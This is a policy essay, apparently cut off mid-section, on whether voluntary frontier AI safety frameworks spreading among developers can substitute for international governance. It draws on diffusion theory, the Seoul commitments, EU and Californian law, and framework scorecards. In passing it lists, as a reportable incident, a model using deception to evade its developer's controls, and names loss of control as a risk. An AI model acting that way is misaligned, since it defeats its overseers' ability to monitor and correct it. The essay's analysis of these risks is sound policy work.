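# Can AI developers copying one another's voluntary safety commitments replace coordinated international governance?

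## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required any of the three companies to publish a framework. Anthropic (2026) described the other two frameworks as "broadly similar" to its own.

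All three are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They published voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law obliges the developer to make. Other developers have since published their own frameworks. If companies adopt one another's promises unprompted, governments might be able to avoid the slow work of agreeing on common international rules. Whether they can depends on what the promises contain, who makes them and what happens when keeping them becomes expensive.

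### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It is made up of if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place first". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person so well that the person had a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. That ability is the "tripwire". The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both conditions are necessary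 because anyone who steals the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

The "if" half of the commitment rests on tests, which developers call evaluations. Ideally, a researcher would give determined amateurs basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. The most common substitute, according to the Carnegie Endowment, is a set of quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but doing well is much weaker evidence that it could,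 because the real task is harder. A developer can allow for this by leaving a buffer, which means requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, before anyone has shown that it has crossed it.

Companies use different terms for the same idea. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards at each higher level and are loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in each of several categories of risk. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability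 Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and "early warning evaluations" meant to give notice before a model reaches them.

The non-profit research organisation METR introduced the concept of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists features they tend to share, including capability thresholds, safeguards, conditions for halting deployment or development, a timetable for testing, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. The update procedure matters because developers write these policies themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

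### From a lone promise to a treaty with inspectors

Peer-to-peer copying means adopting a commitment because another developer has adopted it, with no common body requesting, checking or enforcing it. Two companies that reach the same policy independently, or in response to the same government's request, have not copied each other in this sense. A decision can have several causes, so evidence is needed to determine how much of the spread of frameworks counts as copying.

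The alternative to copying is a coordinating layer, a body or agreement above the individual developers that sets standards, checks conduct or responds to breaches. When this layer spans countries, it is international governance. The term covers everything from joint declarations to binding treaties with inspection. Many existing arrangements fall between copying and the most demanding treaty.

One end of the range is a commitment that a single developer makes on its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Anthropic's own board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the company's Long Term Benefit Trust. If other developers copy the commitment, there are more commitments but still no authority above the developers.

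An industry club adds a common body that the companies themselves support. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose *Our mission* sets out three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. These mandates do not include inspecting or penalising members. *FMF Information Sharing* reports that member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

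In a summit pledge, governments act as hosts and witnesses. The best-known example is the Seoul Commitments, listed on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to name the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not contain the risk, as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

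On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a more recent pledge, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training.

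A single government can broker a voluntary arrangement too. In September 2026 the Trump administration signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

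Law makes the promise binding, at least within one jurisdiction. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, though the developer still defines the thresholds in it. A national law would do the same for a whole country. The European Union's AI Act applies across the member states, and its accompanying code of practice is more specific about thresholds. Companies that sign the code agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

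A treaty with inspectors is at the far end of the range. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors visit industrial plants. For AI, such a treaty has only been proposed. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, for instance, envisages the most powerful states signing first and then having an interest in verifying one another's compliance.

Reach and force both increase along this scale, but not always together. Reach is the number of countries and companies that an arrangement covers, and force is what a developer faces if it ignores the arrangement. The Seoul Commitments have wide reach but no legal force, while California's statute is legally binding but is the act of a single American state. A fair comparison should account for both qualities, and should not set copying against an ideal treaty that no government has offered to sign or against the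 vaguest declaration.

### What it would mean to replace international governance

Copying can replace coordinated international governance only if it does the four jobs that such governance would otherwise do.

Someone has to set a common standard that defines, in the same terms for every developer, what counts as dangerous and what counts as enough protection. In the weapons example, the standard must include the baseline against which testers judge the model's help. Anthropic's 2023 policy compared models with search engines and textbooks, whereas the second version of OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, uses the tools available in 2021. Two companies with different baselines could test the same model carefully and still reach opposite conclusions.

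**Covering every developer that matters.** A developer matters if its models could cause the harm in question. The number can be small, since few companies train frontier models, but gaps are serious because a person looking for weapons advice needs only one capable model that will give it. For other risks, partial coverage may still help considerably.

Most of what a safety framework governs happens inside the company, including the tests it runs and the security around its model weights. Verification means that someone other than the company that made a promise checks whether it is being kept. An auditor, a government inspector or, in principle, a rival could do this.

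**Responding to breaches.** There have to be consequences when a developer breaks a commitment. A court can impose a fine, and a regulator can keep a product off the market. Milder consequences don't require an authority. Customers can leave, employees can resign, and other developers can refuse to cooperate.

None of these four jobs requires an international body by definition. The argument for substitution is that copying, together with the pressure that developers and those around them put on one another, does all four about as well as an international arrangement that governments could realistically build. The standard is only "about as well" because treaties have gaps and inspectors miss things. Copying does have to be what gets the jobs done. If the checking is done under a national law, the result may be good governance, but that job should be credited to the law rather than to copying.

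### The argument in four premises

The argument that copying can replace coordinated international governance runs as follows:

1. Commitments spread to every developer whose conduct matters.
2. The copies keep the substance of the original.
3. Adopters keep their promises when that is costly and rivals do not.
4. Nothing that then remains needs a common authority.

This argument is a reconstruction of what a person would have to believe to think international governance unnecessary. Its most attractive element is the "race to the top", a mechanism that developers have described themselves. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a company whose safeguards lag behind its models must pause the training of more powerful ones until it solves the safety problem. Anthropic hoped that if all frontier developers adopted this standard, competition would push them towards better safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment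 similarly argues that if nobody may deploy a powerful model without strong protections, companies will compete partly on those protections.

The premises about spread and substance concern what developers adopt. A framework can lose content as it spreads, for example if a later version keeps the vocabulary of thresholds but drops the commitment to stop. A developer can also adopt a framework in full on paper without changing its practice, which scholars of organisations call decoupling.

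Keeping a promise is a harder test, and the third premise is deliberately strict. A promise that requires no sacrifice reveals little about the developer making it. The important case is one where a developer must delay a profitable model while a competitor goes ahead and free rides, benefiting from the safety that others' restraint provides without contributing to it. If developers keep their promises even then, there is much less need for outside checks and penalties.

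The last premise concerns problems that would remain even if every relevant developer adopted a strong framework and honoured it. Two developers may still disagree about whether a test result means that a model has crossed a threshold. A government may have secret intelligence about an attack and refuse to share it with a foreign company, and a new developer may appear that has promised nothing. Anyone who accepts the argument must hold that developers can handle such cases among themselves, or that the cases are too minor to matter.

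The argument depends on all four premises. Each can be partly true, or true for some kinds of risk but not others, so the conclusion may hold for only some risks.

Few of the organisations closest to the frameworks have endorsed that conclusion. Anthropic said when it published the 2026 revision that it had originally hoped policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform law. It had expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and had hoped to coordinate with governments worldwide by the time they were needed. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Paris text, according to which no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself. The US administration's position is somewhat closer to substitution. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry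 accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, someone who shares that preference could still want agreements between states.

### Two weaker claims

Much of what people say in favour of voluntary frameworks supports claims weaker than replacement, such as the claim that copying helps. The Carnegie Endowment argues that voluntary if-then commitments let companies try out a system that regulators might later enforce, and give developers a plan for which safeguards they need by when. On this view, copying helps prepare for binding rules, so its success would be a reason to expect more governance.

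The other claim is that copying is the best option available for now. It rests on the political judgement that governments will not agree on anything stronger soon, and on the view that a published framework is better than none. Anthropic's 2026 revision partly reflects this reasoning. The company separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry, and presented its own measures as achievable in the current environment.

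Evidence for either claim may have no bearing on the argument for replacement. A framework that leads one company to build better safeguards has helped, even if three competitors ignore it. If the argument for replacement fails, the frameworks may still be useful. Someone who thinks a treaty is years away can favour copying today and still believe that the risks call for one.

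## How safety frameworks spread from one AI developer to the next

The case for replacing international governance with voluntary copying depends first on commitments spreading to every developer whose conduct matters. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the number of AI developers with a published safety framework rose from three to twelve, which looks like rapid copying. However, some companies may have published because a government asked them to, so copying may not explain all of the increase.

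### Four ways a policy can spread

Political scientists face the same problem when several governments adopt similar policies within a few years. In their introduction to a collection on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) use "diffusion" for cases where other countries' earlier choices systematically influence a government's decision. Their null hypothesis is that each government decided independently, in response to its own circumstances. They describe four mechanisms of diffusion (learning, competition, emulation and coercion), all of which could operate between companies.

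A government learns when another country's experience changes its beliefs about what works. If a policy spreads this way, it should visibly succeed in one place before others adopt it. In AI, one developer's framework would have to catch a danger or prevent a harm, and rivals would then adopt the parts that had worked. Simmons and colleagues point out that governments sometimes draw the wrong lesson from others, and that they can all end up with an inferior policy when everyone follows a few leaders and disregards private information.

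Competition spreads a policy by changing what others gain or lose by adopting it. A country cuts taxes because a rival for the same investment has cut them, whatever its government thinks of the policy itself. If safety frameworks spread this way, developers who compete for the same corporate customers and researchers should publish them soon after one another, while companies in other markets would see no reason to. Competition can also undo restraint. Simmons and colleagues describe countries that keep strict regulation until one of their competitors abandons it.

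Governments that emulate adopt a policy because respected peers or experts treat it as proper. They may be unable to tell whether it works, or to carry it out. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang showing that many countries ratified international treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Among AI developers, the signs of emulation would be borrowed vocabulary, frameworks from companies with no dangerous models to govern, and policies that developers have done little to implement.

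Coercion ranges from military threats and loan conditions to softer pressure, as when a powerful country's policy becomes the obvious one for others to coordinate on. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher must identify the powerful actor, show that it wanted the policy, and trace how it exerted influence. For safety frameworks, the signs would be a government request, a deadline, and a cluster of frameworks published around that date. A summit pledge is at the soft end of the range because a company can decline to sign without penalty. Companies can copy one another through any of the other three mechanisms, but coercion requires an actor with power over them.

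Telling the mechanisms apart takes a great deal of data. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied the anti-smoking laws that the 675 largest US cities adopted between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by the share of a state's population that already lived in cities with such a law. They measured imitation, their word for emulation, by whether the nearest bigger city had one, and competition by the number of people in nearby cities without one, where smokers might take their business.

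When Shipan and Volden looked at imitation alone, a city whose nearest bigger neighbour had acted was three times as likely to adopt the same restriction in a given year. Once they accounted for the other mechanisms, the estimated effect fell by more than half, to odds about 1.6 times as high. Much of what had looked like imitation was learning. The effect of learning lasted, while that of imitation faded within a couple of years. Because of competition, a city was less willing to introduce a restriction the more people lived nearby without one.

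The data on AI companies cover only about twenty firms and three years, which is too little to repeat this analysis. The study is still a useful warning, because simply checking whether followers adopted after leaders greatly overstated the amount of imitation.

### From one framework to twelve

The dates give some indication of which mechanisms were at work.

| Date | Event | Outside party involved |
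|---|---|---|
| 2023 | METR introduces the concept of a frontier safety policy | METR itself, which is not a developer |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP | METR, as the source of the concept |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | No common pledge or law yet |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | No common pledge or law yet, but the Seoul summit is days away |
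| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul Commitments | UK and South Korean governments |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign the AI Safety Commitments | A think tank and an industry alliance, both with ministry backing |
| February 2025 | Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks | Hosts of the summit series |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve published frameworks | |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models begin | EU institutions |
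| December 2025 | METR still counts twelve | |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most likely cases of one developer copying another. They compete directly with Anthropic and published their frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, before either had signed a common pledge to publish one. But METR's concept was available to all three companies, so the dates fit either copying or drawing on the same source.

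The next nine frameworks have a more obvious cause, the Seoul promise to name intolerable risks, which came with a deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, the deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives the date as 10 February 2025. The UK government last updated its list of signatories three days earlier. Signatories also agreed to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments. By March, METR listed twelve frameworks, and its count did not change during the rest of the year. The growth stopped after the deadline, which suggests that the pledge and its date caused much of it.

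All twelve companies on METR's list of published safety frameworks had signed the Seoul Commitments. If frameworks spread mainly by developers copying one another, the list should also include some that had not signed. This evidence is limited because companies already inclined to publish were also the most likely to sign, and three of the twelve had published before the summit. But the pledge asked the others for much the same document as those three had written, so the companies supplied the model and governments got more companies to adopt it.

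Twelve of the pledge's twenty signatories complied. In the December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without setting out a policy on severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The twelve that complied are nine American-owned developers, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. None is Chinese, and the only one with deep European roots, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

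The most recent comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, covers nine leading developers and uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published one, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full framework too. Mistral and Z.ai had both made the Seoul promise two years earlier.

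Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising its RSP. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, five of them from 2026. A developer that modelled its framework on the 2023 text and never updated it would now have a copy of a policy that Anthropic no longer follows, and copying alone does not oblige developers to keep their versions aligned.

### China's industry commitments

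China is the hardest test of the premise that AI developers copy one another's safety commitments, because its companies train some of the most capable models outside the United States and only one of them, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) compared the two texts for the Carnegie Endowment in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Both commit companies to red-teaming (attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour), being open about what the models can and cannot do, and having internal structures responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that there are good reasons to believe the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text.

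Singer thinks Chinese policymakers often prepare to join an international effort by first creating a domestic version, because an idea with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy at home. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the UK-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. This looks like emulation in which the borrower creates its own version of the policy.

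The idea of safety commitments reached Chinese companies partly through governments, not only from their American rivals. The organisers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese developers before the summit. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the December pledge, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. The alliance had drawn up an earlier self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company invited to sign in 2024 could therefore reasonably expect rules to follow.

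The two pledges also differ on red lines, the point that matters most for safety frameworks. The Seoul text centres on these levels of risk that companies should not cross, and on what companies will do if they reach them. The Chinese text has no equivalent, but it is more detailed on data and infrastructure security and includes a line on safeguards for open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines might have seemed too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

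Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments and publish frameworks. The general language of safety did reach China, and the signatories came to include 01.AI and MiniMax as well as Zhipu. But as of December 2025, METR had found no framework from any of the three for putting that language into practice.

### Why similar documents do not prove copying

The twelve frameworks are similar in content and wording. According to METR, all twelve describe safeguards for deployment, and nine set capability thresholds. Microsoft grades dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four terms that OpenAI used in 2023. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" in name.

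The political scientist Gilardi (2016) warns against reading too much into similarities between policies. Diffusion is the process by which one adopter's policies influence another's. Convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike, is an outcome that can also result from other causes, such as common pressure. Signatories of the Seoul Commitments all agreed to set thresholds, so thresholds in a signatory's 2025 framework are weak evidence that it copied another developer.

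Shared advisers are another explanation. METR has written example frameworks and offers to help developers that are considering one, and the Frontier Model Forum has published a brief on the components a framework should have. Two companies that follow the same template will produce similar documents even if neither has looked at the other's. Staff also move between developers and take ideas with them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A new employer may adopt these ideas without considering what the old one has published.

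The differences between the frameworks also suggest that any copying was selective. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise the risks of particular uses, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Companies learning from one another would normally adopt the best features of each framework, but most of these companies published a framework without doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the twelve, reports that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

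Better evidence of copying would be testimony or drafts from the people who wrote a framework, showing that they had worked from a rival's text. Another sign would be an arbitrary feature, such as an unusual cut-off or a mistake, that appears in two frameworks but not in METR's templates or the Seoul text. It would also be informative if a developer that had signed no pledge and was subject to no relevant law published a framework soon after its closest competitor did.

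Some of the clearest evidence that developers respond to their peers comes from cases where they loosen their commitments, because they then refer openly to one another's conduct, which they rarely do when they adopt a framework. Gilardi observes that researchers can study how policies are abandoned in the same way as how they are adopted. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own, and that some made their commitments depend on what competitors do.

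### How the frameworks entered law

While companies were revising their frameworks, legislators were turning them into legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. Companies may choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which can demand information or recall a model, was to begin enforcing them a year later.

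The code's safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. The chapter covers Chinese and American developers on the same terms as European ones, because coverage depends on where a company offers its model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

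The EU's Code of Practice draws on the voluntary frameworks. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that the code's "safety and security frameworks" are what companies call responsible scaling policies or preparedness frameworks. The code goes further than most of them. Signatories must address four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA included manipulation among their main risks. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it.

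California's SB 53 reserves its framework duty for large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that earn more than $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers escape this duty, but they too must report any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The Future of Life Institute sets out the four kinds of incident that count:

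- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control over a model that results in death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. Its legislators seem to have copied California's four-part definition of an incident, since the two are the same, but they allow only 72 hours for a report. In both states the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU code, companies have 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

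These laws have already affected what companies write. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident, a gap the Californian deadline fills for the incidents it covers. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework describing how it will detect and report incidents under the Californian and European rules. The institute also observed that the five companies with frameworks each published or updated a fuller version as American and European deadlines approached. In Simmons and colleagues' terms, much of the spread of frameworks is now due to coercion.

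The laws would probably have been much harder to write without the companies' example. This supports a weaker claim than the first premise, that copying makes regulation easier. It does not show that copying alone would have spread the frameworks further, since their number had stopped growing at twelve.

### Who stays outside

Developers without safety frameworks are building highly capable models. When Singer wrote in January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released open-source reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, though OpenAI had already shown a considerably stronger successor, o3. Singer also ranked Alibaba's and Tencent's models at or near the frontier. Four of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute chose to assess in its 2026 index lack a full framework.

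A company without a framework may still be regulated, and its leaders may still care about safety. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities. The institute says these rules do not directly target catastrophic risks, and it attributes much of the Chinese companies' rating to regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. Z.ai has not published a framework, but its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, unlike the corporate leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

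The gap is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw a model, but it loses these controls over any copies downloaded after a public release. If only the leading developers hold back a dangerous capability, their restraint protects the public only until an open-weight model acquires it, so its value depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

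According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for less than $50 a run in some cases. If the company restricts access to such a model, software makers can use the lag to repair the flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. A few months might be enough to fix most of a browser's known vulnerabilities, but would be far too short to develop and stockpile vaccines against an engineered disease.

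Pausing development is riskier for the leaders than restricting access, because followers can use the time to overtake them. If open-weight developers are six months behind and advance at the same pace as the leaders, a nine-month pause by the leaders alone would let the followers catch up after six months and finish three months ahead. This calculation may overstate the danger, since followers also learn from the leaders' published methods and might slow down without them. But the shorter the lag, the sooner the leaders lose their lead if they pause to work on safeguards that nobody else adopts.

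Peer pressure is unlikely to close this gap. According to Simmons and colleagues, competition spreads policies among companies or countries that contend for the same business. Zhipu, for example, ranked third among suppliers of language models to Chinese businesses when Singer wrote, and an American company's framework draws few customers away from Zhipu in that market. China's industry ministry has much more influence over Zhipu's decisions than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and other governments, unlike rival companies, can reach the ministry through diplomacy.

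## What the copied frameworks promise and whether companies keep to them

The twelve developers with safety frameworks may have copied one another's headings but not the commitments. If so, the second premise of the argument for replacement, that the copies keep the substance of the original, is false.

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why copied procedures often fail to change how an organisation works. Organisations such as schools and hospitals adopt formal procedures partly because outsiders expect them to. The procedures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work, and following them closely may even get in the way. Managers may therefore keep the procedures while staff go on working as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This can happen without dishonesty, as when a company publishes a sincere plan for testing its models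 but never hires enough people to run the tests.

A company can break a promise only if the promise is reasonably definite. Many frameworks omit a commitment or word it so loosely that no conduct would break it. Anyone can find these faults by reading the document. It is much harder to find out whether a company carries out a firm commitment, because outsiders cannot see most of the relevant conduct.

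### Which elements the frameworks contain

In December 2025 METR recorded which of nine common elements appeared in each of the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 | |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
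| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine elements, while Cohere has four. Companies, especially the larger developers, have therefore copied the outline of a framework fairly well. But some of the missing elements are important. A quarter of the frameworks set no conditions for halting deployment, though halting conditions are the part of a framework most likely to make a company give up a product. Five don't commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, so it could test carelessly, underestimate the model and conclude that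 the model had crossed no threshold.

METR's figures for halting are probably too high by now, because it counted before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute reported four retreats from pause promises, including Anthropic's. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's reviewers described these changes as "moving the goalposts" and thought they had undermined frameworks across the industry.

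### Whether the promises are specific enough to break

METR's table records whether an element is present, and a single vague sentence can be enough for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, examines the wording more closely. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the matter, 25% if it addresses it in part, and 75% if it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. "We will" earns a higher score than "we may consider". The paper weights the criteria by importance and combines them into four equally weighted dimensions.

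Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The other seven companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 18%, and the median was 18%.

Some of SaferAI's low scores are for elements that METR had counted as present. METR found a timetable for evaluations in nine frameworks, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve 10% or less for how often they required tests. At least four of the timetables METR counted therefore contained almost nothing definite. All twelve frameworks provide for accountability, yet seven scored zero on internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

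Promises to halt development had the same weakness. No framework scored above 50% on whether the company had clearly committed to halting if its safeguards proved insufficient. xAI's framework was one of the four that reached 50%, though in it the company said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It would be very difficult to show that xAI had broken this promise.

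Thresholds are often just as hard to apply. Several companies promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to cause harm, without defining "meaningful". None sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but as SaferAI notes, it does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Companies that promise to prevent severe harm can therefore mean very different amounts of harm, so copying has not yet produced a common standard even where companies give figures.

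SaferAI's scores call for caution. The researchers chose an aspirational benchmark, so 18% does not mean that the median company manages 18% of its risks. They assessed whether a company described a process, so a company could score well even if it set a threshold too high to be useful. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. Other assessors put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta because they also considered research and other evidence of safety work. However, SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check a judgement against the framework's text.

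### How far copying could go

The study's most useful figure for judging copying is the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion. Take two of the governance criteria, for example. On external audit, G42 scored 90% and Anthropic 75%. On having an executive responsible for risk, Anthropic scored 75% and G42 25%. If these were the only criteria and counted equally, Anthropic would average 75% and G42 57.5%. A company that copied G42's provisions on audit and Anthropic's on the risk executive would score 82.5%, more than either.

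Across all 65 criteria, the peer ceiling is 54%.

| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

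The typical company had adopted only a small part of what its competitors had published. Its framework scored 18%, but could have scored 54% by including provisions already public in competitors' frameworks. Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points this way.

Governance has the widest gap, which is surprising if companies are learning from one another. Banks and companies in other industries have long used risk committees, audits and risk officers, and AI developers could introduce them without a scientific breakthrough. SaferAI suggests that developers may not have adopted governance practices that already exist, whereas the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

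The same figure implies that if the median company copied everything its peers did best, it would gain 36 points and still be 46 points short of the benchmark. Companies can't copy a provision that none of them has written, such as a stated limit on the probability of severe harm. A developer would have to write it first, or an outside body would have to ask for it.

The ceiling may overstate what is practical. A provision that suits one company may not suit another, and companies outside the five that SaferAI considered leaders in capability scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Ambitious promises are easier to make for a company whose models are unlikely to trigger them. The ceiling is also based on early documents, most of them published in the year or so after the Seoul summit, and companies might borrow more from one another as they revise them.

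### What happened when companies revised

Two companies issued new versions of their frameworks while SaferAI was doing its research, and both loosened some of their commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it said only that it might give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "may notify". An earlier draft had specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4, which the company had released the month before, exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

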